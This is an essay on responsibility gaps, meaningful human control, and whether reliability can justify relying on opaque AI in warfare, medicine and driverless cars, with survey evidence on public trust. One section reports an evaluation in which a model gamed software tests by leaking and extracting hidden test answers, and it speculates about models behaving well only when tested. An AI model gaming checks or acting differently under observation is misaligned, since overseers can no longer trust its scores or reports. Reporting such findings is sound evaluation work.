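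One test for tracking is whether the system would have responded differently if the facts had been different. The truck was carrying flour, but the software would have drawn the same box if it had been carrying shells, so it did not respond to the difference that mattered to the commander. The system still fails the test if it includes the operator, because she could see the box but not the cargo and would have pressed the same button either way. More time might not have saved the driver, given automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

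Tracing fails as well, because no one has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The developers know about the headlights but assume that the operator checks every truck, so they don't think the strikes are their responsibility. The operator expects to be blamed if something goes wrong, but nobody has told her about the headlights. The commander accepts responsibility for the strike, but a short training course left her believing that the software could recognise ammunition trucks by their loads. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders who overestimate it, and conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap. An inquiry would probably start with the operator, whom some writers would call a moral crumple zone because she takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

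The verdict would be different if the army had sent the commander a report about the headlights and she hadn't bothered to read it. She would then have been in a position to understand the system, and the driver's death would trace back to her.

The army could also fix the system without giving the operator more to do. It could retrain the software on videos of civilian convoys at night, use it only on roads that civilians cannot reach, and teach commanders what the software gets wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that driverless cars that deal badly with cyclists could stay under meaningful human control if cars and cyclists had separate lanes. After such changes, the army might have more moral control than before even if it removed the "approve" button.

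Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with critics such as Peter Asaro, who thinks that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They agree with the scholar Roorda that a commander can control a weapon through the decision to deploy it, but they doubt his claim that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. A rule can require generals to understand a weapon and the conditions of its use without ensuring that they do. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would need to know before using an autonomous drone: how accurate it is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that place, whether the staff could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained.

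Meaningful human control also doesn't make a weapon good. A commander who knows that her weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it for an unlawful attack, meets both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly guilty. The word "relevant" in the tracking condition also leaves room for dispute, since two governments could agree on the definition but disagree about whose moral reasons a weapon should respond to. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, likewise finds current accounts ambiguous and tries to make the idea easier for designers to use.

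### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias and Sparrow concentrated on culpability, which is only one kind of responsibility that can be missing. A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. AI makes such excuses more common because it makes outcomes harder to predict and involves more people in producing them.

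A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own conduct to those who ask about it. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis, and the operator in the drone case could say only that there was a red box. Public accountability, Bovens's relation between an official and a forum, suffers when a government agency hands decisions to software engineers and private contractors whose work no public body examines. In the drone case, a parliamentary committee might find that the developers' company treats its training data as a trade secret.

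Unlike these three, active responsibility is a forward-looking duty to prevent harm. A gap opens when people are unaware of that duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Examples include the developers who knew about the headlights and left the problem to somebody else, and soldiers who know the law but have too little training to resist pressure from their superiors to use a weapon in a certain way.

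The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing about another. Making the army compensate the driver's family regardless of fault wouldn't tell them why he died. Software that displayed the reasons for each box might reveal the problem with the headlights, but it wouldn't make anyone feel responsible for fixing it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call excessive faith in a single technical or legal remedy "solutionism". They also note that some of these gaps predate AI, since large bureaucracies already had the problem of many hands.

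### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) argues that technology creates no such gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of machine. Tigard opposes both those who would halt AI because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

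One can also challenge the premise that commanders lack control. An officer who can leave the weapon in its hangar decides whether it endangers anybody, even if she can't choose its target. Officers have much the same control over the soldiers under their command. They can't make each soldier's decisions, but they choose whom to send, where and with what orders. Nobody thinks a soldier's free will excuses an officer who sent a known murderer into a village.

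The best reply, I​n short, is to ask what exactly the officer is guilty of.

Suppose the officer tested the weapon thoroughly and used it only where she had good reason to think it safe, but it still bombed the surrendering soldiers. If a human pilot had done this against orders, he would be guilty of a war crime, while an officer who had chosen and trained him with care would be guilty of nothing. Replacing the pilot with a machine doesn't make the officer any guiltier, so nobody is guilty of the killing. She still has plenty to answer for because she controlled the deployment, including why she used the weapon at all.

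This reply shows that culpability gaps are possible, but not that they are common or always bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller that we already live with such gaps. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of autonomous systems if their use reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and keeps failures to the lowest technically feasible level. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that people should sometimes welcome a gap because some moral choices are tragic whoever makes them.

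Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users, and changes as it learns. The objection is fair at present, but would weaken as courts and engineers agreed on standards.

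Medicine has a less drastic option. Nyholm and Lang accept that opaque diagnostic systems create responsibility gaps, and propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault. They think this would make it permissible to use such systems in health care. A hospital could take responsibility for system A's errors in this way. It is harder to see how an officer could do the same for a war crime. A volunteer can apologize or pay compensation, but a court shouldn't convict someone merely because she volunteered.

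### What the objection to autonomous weapons rests on

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sort the objections to autonomous weapons into three groups. The first is about reliability. Noel Sharkey, Asaro and others argue that robots of the near future won't be able to tell combatants from civilians, or judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, as the laws of war require. The second, which the Holy See has made, is that a machine should never decide whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced it is. The third is the responsibility gap.

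"Meaningful human control" appeals to people who hold any of these views, which helps explain its success in diplomacy. At United Nations talks on conventional weapons, Denmark said all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and Croatia said a ban on weapons without it should not be unthinkable. By November 2015, nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. A government can support such a demand without saying whether more accurate weapons would change its mind.

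US policy refers to human judgment rather than human control. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote an analyst who considers "judgment" more passive and less precise than "control". The directive addresses reliability by requiring realistic testing, and responsibility by expecting the people who authorise or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

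*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a more recent defence of military AI, argues that human decisions in combat have always been opaque, because fear, faulty memory and lack of time shape them. An AI system can at least record what information it considered and which options it rejected, and a court or a superior can use that record to hold the commander to account. On this view, the ethical problem with AI is that its behaviour may not be predictable enough, not that machines can't be responsible.

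Records would help with moral and public accountability. In the drone case, they might show that the software had never distinguished flour from shells. But if the commander had done everything right, the records would show that too, and the culpability gap would remain.

Suppose autonomous weapons became so reliable that they caused only two unlawful killings in a thousand attacks, while human soldiers committed ten. A court could try someone for each of the soldiers' killings, but nobody would be to blame for the weapons'. Reliability would then be a reason to favour the weapons. Anyone who had opposed them only because they would kill more civilians should now support them, once convinced that the figures would hold in a real war.

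The Holy See's objection would still apply, because it doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. Only part of Sparrow's would. He argued that armies would commit more crimes if nobody could prosecute them, but the figures already show fewer crimes. His other argument, that respect for the people we kill requires that somebody can be responsible for their deaths, would remain. Because he treats this as a necessary condition of fighting justly, he would have to reject the weapon even though it spares eight people whom soldiers would have killed unlawfully. Those eight might reasonably object to being put at greater risk out of respect for them.

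## Arguments that reliability is enough

If the hospital chooses system B over system A so that a doctor is accountable, about fifty more people in every thousand get the wrong diagnosis. Those who think reliability is enough argue on behalf of these fifty, as they do for the eight people whom a more reliable weapon would spare, but they disagree about what reliability is enough for. It might be enough for a doctor to believe A's diagnosis, for her to act on it, or for the hospital to be justified in installing A, and an argument for one of these may not establish the others.

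### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that good results can justify using an opaque AI system, one whose designers know how they trained it but cannot follow how it reaches a particular result. He compared such systems to drugs like aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use these drugs because patients got better.

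London also argues that explanations have done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, and only a series of clinical trials showed that it was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work. Where theories are this unreliable, London thinks careful tests are a better basis for confidence than an explanation. He adds that preferring a simpler but less accurate system puts patients at risk unless they get something else in return.

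This is a good argument against requiring every AI system to be explainable, but people do answer for aspirin. A company makes it, a regulator can withdraw it, and a doctor who gives it to the wrong patient may have to justify the decision. London doesn't object to any of this. He wants regulators to restrict each AI system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and he presents this restriction as a way of promoting accountability. He also wants trials that compare the system with standard care, and further checks once it is in use. A hospital that followed his advice would need people to do all this for system A.

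### Believing a result without understanding it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a result that she can't trace. They imagine dose-AI, a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A second program written to explain dose-AI may be just as opaque, and the doctor would need a reason to believe its explanation. Under their alternative, computational reliabilism, she is justified in believing a dose is right if the process that produced it gives right results most of the time.

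A user needs evidence that the program is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether those results reflect something real or a quirk of the model. They can also study where earlier versions succeeded and failed, and ask experts to judge the results. Durán and Jongsma give particular weight to expert judgement, because so much of medicine depends on it.

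"Most of the time" is a vague standard, and how many errors we can tolerate depends on how much harm they do. A dosing program that was right 95% of the time would meet the definition, but nobody should use it if the other 5% of its doses were lethal.

Durán and Jongsma use "trust" loosely, to mean believing that a result is correct, and they deny that this belief alone justifies acting. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both doctors accept the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to remain involved in decisions and accountable for them, as they already are when they use MRI scanners whose workings they don't fully understand. Véliz, Prunkl and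 colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

The amount of deliberation needed between believing an AI's output and acting on it varies greatly. If an X-ray program reliably detects a broken wrist, there may be little to deliberate about. The baby's case is different because the prediction is uncertain and the treatment can do harm, so the parents might reasonably ask the doctor to explain her decision.

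### Knowing when to rely on a system

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree with Ryan that people should not place moral trust in AI. They take trusting someone to mean expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons, and no present system can act on moral reasons. Their more original claim is that even if a system could act on moral reasons, it wouldn't help much.

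Dorsch and Deroy discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that scores reports of child maltreatment. Above a certain score, an investigation is mandatory. Below it, a human screener decides whether to investigate and treats the score as one piece of information. She needs to know when the score is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy ask us to imagine that a morally perfect person replaces the program. The screener could be sure that this person meant well, but she still couldn't tell whether a particular score was correct, because a good person doesn't necessarily know which circumstances predict abuse. Knowing the program's emotions wouldn't help her either. If the program reported that fear rather than sadness had led it to a score of 15 out of 20, she would still have to find out what there was to be afraid of.

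On this view, moral trust is useful mainly when there is no record of past performance. You might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they will be careful. For the programs Dorsch and Deroy have in mind, developers can instead measure performance on cases with known answers.

Dorsch and Deroy therefore want programs to report how likely each result is to be right, preferably with an explanation. A screener should treat a score of 18 out of 20 very differently if it is reported with 80% confidence rather than 20%. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which such information helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI system.

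Suppose system A is right 99% of the time on 900 scans and only 59% of the time on another hundred. It is right 95% of the time overall, but a doctor can't tell from that figure which scans to doubt. If A labelled each scan with the correct percentage, she could reread the hundred doubtful ones, which include 41 of its 50 errors, though she might not correct them. This works only if the labels are accurate, so that A is correct on 59% of the scans it labels "59%". Dorsch and Deroy are a little careless here, because one of the measures they suggest is the F1 score. It combines the share of a program's alarms that are genuine with the share of genuine cases it finds. It describes performance on a whole test set, so it would be the same for every scan. The doctor needs a separate probability for each scan, which Dorsch and Deroy also mention.

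A bigger difficulty is that a program may reliably predict something other than what matters. Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to programs that developers can test against right answers. But the Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long term, which isn't the same as whether a child is in danger. Parents in custody battles sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the tool tends to raise the score as reports accumulate. If repeated reports also lead to more visits from the authorities, the tool could predict those visits well and still be a poor guide to which children need help.

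Dorsch and Deroy's argument is also about the screener, who has to decide how to use a score. A family that the authorities wrongly investigate may instead want to know why the agency chose to predict that outcome and who will put the mistake right. Dorsch and Deroy give good reasons for thinking that the program itself needn't answer to the family, but those reasons leave open whether someone else must.

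### Giving a system discretion

Some philosophers try to specify who has which obligations when a doctor stops checking an AI program's results. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, develops the idea that to trust something is to grant it discretionary authority. A doctor who reads only the scans the program flags has given it discretion over the rest, whereas one who reads every scan herself before looking at the program's results has only consulted it.

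This raises the question of who takes on the obligations that come with the authority. Mainz discusses Hatherley's argument that a patient's trust morally obliges the doctor to do what the patient entrusted to her. Software has no obligations, so Nickel proposes that the AI practitioners behind the program exercise the authority through it and commit themselves when they invite doctors to trust it. A program's good record could therefore be an excellent reason to give it discretion without releasing the practitioners from their obligations if it fails.

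In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi treat trust as the opposite of monitoring, and link a system's trustworthiness to how much its users need to monitor it. This fits ordinary speech fairly well, but it creates a problem for anyone who relies on a system's record. A hospital that stops monitoring a system because its record is good also stops adding to that record, and may not notice if the system gets worse.

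In their 2024 conference paper *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock look for a standard of trustworthiness between full moral agency and mere reliability. Requiring full moral agency would make it nonsense to speak of trustworthy AI, while requiring only reliability would make a good hammer trustworthy. They treat an AI system as part of an institution, and say it is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally salient facts, and publicly provides evidence of both. They apply this standard only to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm.

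Suppose a system ranks patients for liver transplants by how long they are likely to survive. Patients from remote villages have done worse because they missed follow-up appointments, so the system ranks them lower. It may be very competent at predicting survival, but it is not trustworthy under this account if living far away shouldn't count against anybody. The hospital could test for this by changing only a patient's address, and responding to moral facts would then be another kind of reliability. But someone would first have to decide what the right ranking was, and that can't be determined from accuracy figures. Requiring public evidence also secures only transparency, not accountability in Bovens's sense.

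### The cost of waiting

None of these accounts says what a hospital should do if it can have a more reliable system now but nobody has agreed to answer for it. Suppose the hospital sees 20,000 patients a year and one misdiagnosis in ten is fatal. With B, about 200 patients a year die of a wrong diagnosis, and with A about 100. Each month that the hospital puts off installing A costs about eight lives. Someone who concludes that it should install A immediately is assuming four things:

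- A will cause fewer deaths than B among this hospital's own patients.
- Until the hospital installs A, it will go on using B.
- The hospital can't get anyone to answer for A without losing a good deal of time or accuracy.
- Preventing the extra deaths matters more than having someone to answer for the deaths that still occur.

Sparrow would reject the last assumption for killing in war. It is much harder to reject in a hospital, because patients go there to get well and have no obvious reason to accept twice the risk of a fatal misdiagnosis so that their families can question a doctor afterwards. Even if fewer people died overall, using A could still be unjust. A might misdiagnose some patients whom B would have diagnosed correctly, and if most of them belonged to one ethnic group, they could reasonably object.

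The weakest assumption is that the hospital has to choose between accuracy and accountability, since it could agree to answer for A's errors. If it refused for fear of lawsuits, a government that insisted on accountability would delay A, and patients would die. But the hospital would share the blame for that delay, since it could have ended it. The argument is stronger against requirements that make A perform worse. If doctors had to approve each diagnosis and often overruled A when it was right, some patients would die as a result.

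Everything else depends on A causing fewer deaths, and someone has to establish that empirically before the hospital can rely on it.

### How much a clean record proves

Common errors are easy to measure. If the hospital tried A on a thousand patients and B on a thousand others, and A came out five percentage points ahead, the margin of error on that lead would be only about 2.3 points. Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare, and even a dangerous system may go a long time without causing one.

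Suppose each use of a system has the same probability *p* of causing a failure. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we ask which *p* would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If A reads 300 scans without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

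In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

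Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only about a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without causing a death. A car as safe as human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over that distance. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that developers would need to observe 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%.

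Testing for less serious accidents takes far fewer miles. Americans reported 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and their operators can collect data on this scale. But a low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car might be excellent at avoiding scrapes in car parks and still, on rare occasions, fail to recognise a pedestrian.

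Others have criticised such calculations. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models calling for billions of miles use a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a different method for fleets with at most ten fatal crashes. This objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a mailing list for safety engineers, was disappointed that the RAND work ignored two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman called the RAND work dated and pointed to many threats to the validity of conclusions from such calculations.

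The most serious difficulty is the assumption that every mile is equally dangerous. One engineer on that list calculated that a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to match the human crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the condition that they drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles driven in sunshine are weak evidence of how safely a car drives in snow. Software updates cause a similar problem, because the old version's miles are evidence about the new version only if the two behave alike.

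Medical systems have the same problem when they move to a new hospital. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and at a hospital in Copenhagen. Using a system can also change the conditions it works in. London discusses a neural network that correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could do without intensive care, some of those patients would probably have died, and the network's excellent test results would not have revealed the danger. London recommends using a system only for the decision on which it has been tested.

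### Who decides what counts as success

Evaluators of AI agents may have to decide what counts as a failure, whereas a death on the road is fairly easy to recognise as one. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs long software tasks. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

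The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

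| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each way of treating the cheating has some merit. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors,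 based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Anyone who relies on such a figure therefore also relies on METR's judgement, and has reason to ask who can question METR. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or accountability.

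METR raises a problem that London's comparison with drugs leaves out. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to spot. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Aspirin works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. A longer record of good test results would add little evidence of reliability if the model had recognised every test.

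### Better measurement

A reliabilist can accept all these difficulties and reply that the right response is better measurement. Developers could use simulations and tests that resemble real work more closely. Hospitals could check a system on their own patients before relying on it, and independent evaluators could publish results under several scoring rules, as METR did. Kalra and Paddock similarly call for new ways to demonstrate safety and for regulations that can change as evidence comes in, though they expect some uncertainty to remain.

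The reliabilist can add that accountability doesn't make up for missing evidence. If nobody knows how often a car kills people, a passenger learns little about her risk from knowing whom her family could sue. As a deterrent, the threat of a lawsuit helps her only by making the cars more reliable. Human experts also rarely have the kind of record that people demand of machines. The doctor in system B may never have read 300 scans under test conditions, and a medical licence doesn't show how often its holder makes mistakes.

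This reply is convincing about what makes it reasonable to *rely* on a system, but it doesn't follow that a hospital or a regulator can do without control and accountability while the evidence is still coming in. Developers can't drive 275 million miles before they put the first passenger in a car, so most evidence about rare deaths has to come from cars already in use. Someone has to count the deaths honestly, have the power to take the cars off the road if there are too many, and answer for leaving them there. Otherwise, a fleet that was worse than human drivers could go on killing passengers for years while its developers waited for clear statistics.

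A reliabilist values these arrangements because they prevent deaths and produce evidence, and thinks people could relax them as the record grew. Relaxing them might be reasonable for a program that never changes and always does the same job. But if the developers replace the software every few months, the record may never become long enough.

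## What surveys and citizens' juries say people want

So far the dispute has been about what would justify relying on a system like A. Researchers can also ask the patients whose scans it would read what would make them trust it. Their answers don't show that trust in A would be warranted, but they matter because patients may refuse a system they distrust and voters can demand laws against it.

### Asking what would make people trust AI

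Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. A team at the University of Melbourne ran it with money from the university and from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Participants said whether various conditions would make them "more willing to trust an AI system". These are the results for the conditions closest to control, accountability and performance:

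| Condition | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having the system use their data | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party vouches for it | 74% |

A two-point difference between differently worded statements means very little, so it doesn't show that people care slightly less about accountability than about accuracy. People said they wanted somebody to monitor the system's accuracy, which is a form of control, and none of the statements is about how accurate the system is. The statement about accountability also covers less than Bovens's definition, since it doesn't mention anyone who could question the person accountable.

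Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system because one expects it to work well, which is closer to reliance than to trust in Baier's sense. By this measure, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, and 52% were willing to do so in health care. More people believed in AI's technical ability, such as giving accurate output (65%), than believed it was safe and ethically sound (52%). In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share who said safeguards like those in the table would increase their trust rose from 72% to 80%.

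The team also used a statistical model to estimate which beliefs best predict trust. Confidence in institutions was the strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for the benefits people expected from AI and −0.08 for their worries about its risks. This confidence combines the beliefs that current laws and safeguards are adequate and that companies, governments and others will use AI in the public interest. The result doesn't show whether accountability matters more than accuracy, because the model includes belief in AI's accuracy in its measure of trust. The survey also covers only one point in time, and people who trust AI for some other reason may assume that the law must be adequate.

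That assumption would often be uninformed. About 43% of participants thought current laws and safeguards were sufficient, but 83% weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. So at least roughly a quarter thought the safeguards were sufficient without being aware of any such rules. Believing that there are good laws may well lead people to trust AI, but it doesn't justify their trust if they don't know what the laws are.

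Ignorance alone can't explain the wish for control, because AI experts share it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with a separate sample of AI experts. According to eWeek, 47% of the 1,013 experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Yet both groups wanted more personal control over AI, and both worried that regulation would fall short.

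A patient has personal control if she can refuse to let AI read her scan, even if nobody supervises the AI. A doctor who can overrule the AI's diagnosis has operational control, but the patient has no control if she had no say in whether the hospital used the AI.

### Why agreement cannot rank the two

Participants can agree that monitoring, human override and accountability would all increase their trust without having to give anything up. Their agreement suggests that they value both accuracy and having someone to answer for the system, but we can't tell from it how much of one they would trade for the other. Someone who would give up half a percentage point of accuracy to have a named doctor would tick the same boxes as someone who would give up twenty points, though only the second would choose the system with a named doctor if it were much less accurate.

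In one question, Gillespie and colleagues asked participants to choose the most acceptable way to divide managerial decisions, such as hiring and pay rises, between humans and AI. The most popular answer, chosen by 45%, was that humans should have 75% of the say. Another 29% wanted an even split, 14% wanted no AI involvement, and 12% wanted AI to have most or all of the say.

This is a clear preference for human control, but the question gave no information about how well managers or software make such decisions. Someone who chose "75% human" may value human control in itself or think that managers make fewer mistakes than software. In the second case, she cares about reliability, and good evidence that the software did better should change her mind.

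People also don't always use the control they ask for. Two-thirds of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This is consistent with the 84% who want humans to be able to correct a system, since people can want that ability and seldom use it. But it means that answers about oversight may not predict how much overseeing people will do.

### Choosing between policies

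In a study from July 2026, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did make people choose, though between policies rather than systems. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

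- They aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would be either national or international.

When choosing between two proposals, people on average chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as strong. The 12-point figure somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time.

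The preferences also varied by country and by use. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms develop the rules. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between firms and governments. In China, the preference for safety was too weak to be statistically significant.

A preference for safety could support either side of the dispute about trust, because a law might make people safer by requiring AI systems to make fewer errors or by requiring a human to supervise them. The experiment didn't separate these two possibilities. The preference for government rules is closer to a demand for accountability, but it concerns who writes the rules, not who is held responsible for a mistake. The experiment also illustrates why it matters to make people choose, because even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale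 when participants rated each proposal separately.

### Explanation against accuracy

Other researchers have asked people to choose between accurate systems and systems that can explain their decisions. Explanations help make people accountable, since a doctor who knows why a program flagged a scan can better explain her decision to a patient or a tribunal. But as Bryson argued, a hospital can be accountable for an opaque system too.

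Officials can also avoid answering for a system that is easy to explain. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) mentions a case in which administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers did. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was in fact a relatively simple handwritten formula.

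Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, all American except for one British sample of 246. In the first four studies, people rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". In the two nationally representative samples, the average was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important". People wanted explanations more for parole decisions than for software that organises photographs. They also wanted them more when a system allocated something scarce, such as limited vaccines.

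In one of these studies, half of the 170 participants read about AI systems that only made recommendations to a person, and the other half read about systems that made the decisions. The median rating was 4 in both groups. People are apparently not much less interested in an AI's reasons when a human makes the final decision, although such a small study could have missed a modest difference.

In a fifth study, participants rated how important explanation was for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. They rated it slightly less important for the more accurate systems, but the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level. They did not yet have to give up any accuracy to get an explanation.

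The last two studies made participants trade accuracy against explainability with a slider. At one end was an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and at the other was one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". In the first study, 112 people set the slider for five uses of AI: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving seats to standby passengers. They saw each use in four versions, which combined high or low stakes with plentiful or scarce resources. The second study had 1,344 participants, who each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity.

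In both studies the average setting was on the accuracy side of the midpoint of zero, at −0.36 and −0.32. People moved further towards accuracy when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them rate explanation as more important. But these two effects were extremely small in the larger study.

These attitudes needn't be inconsistent, though Nussberger and colleagues call them capricious. For example, if higher stakes double the value of each point of accuracy and raise the value of an explanation by half, people will rate explanation as more important than before and still be willing to give up more of it for accuracy.

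The preference for accuracy was also modest. Answers varied widely, and the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably leaned the other way. Participants had read that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the word "mistakes" may have inflated the value people placed on accuracy.

The ends of the slider are a bigger problem. People want explanations partly to catch errors, but a completely accurate system makes none, and an explanation of a system that is never right isn't worth much. The slider also doesn't show whether people would prefer a 95% accurate system without explanations to a 90% accurate one with them.

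### Two citizens' juries

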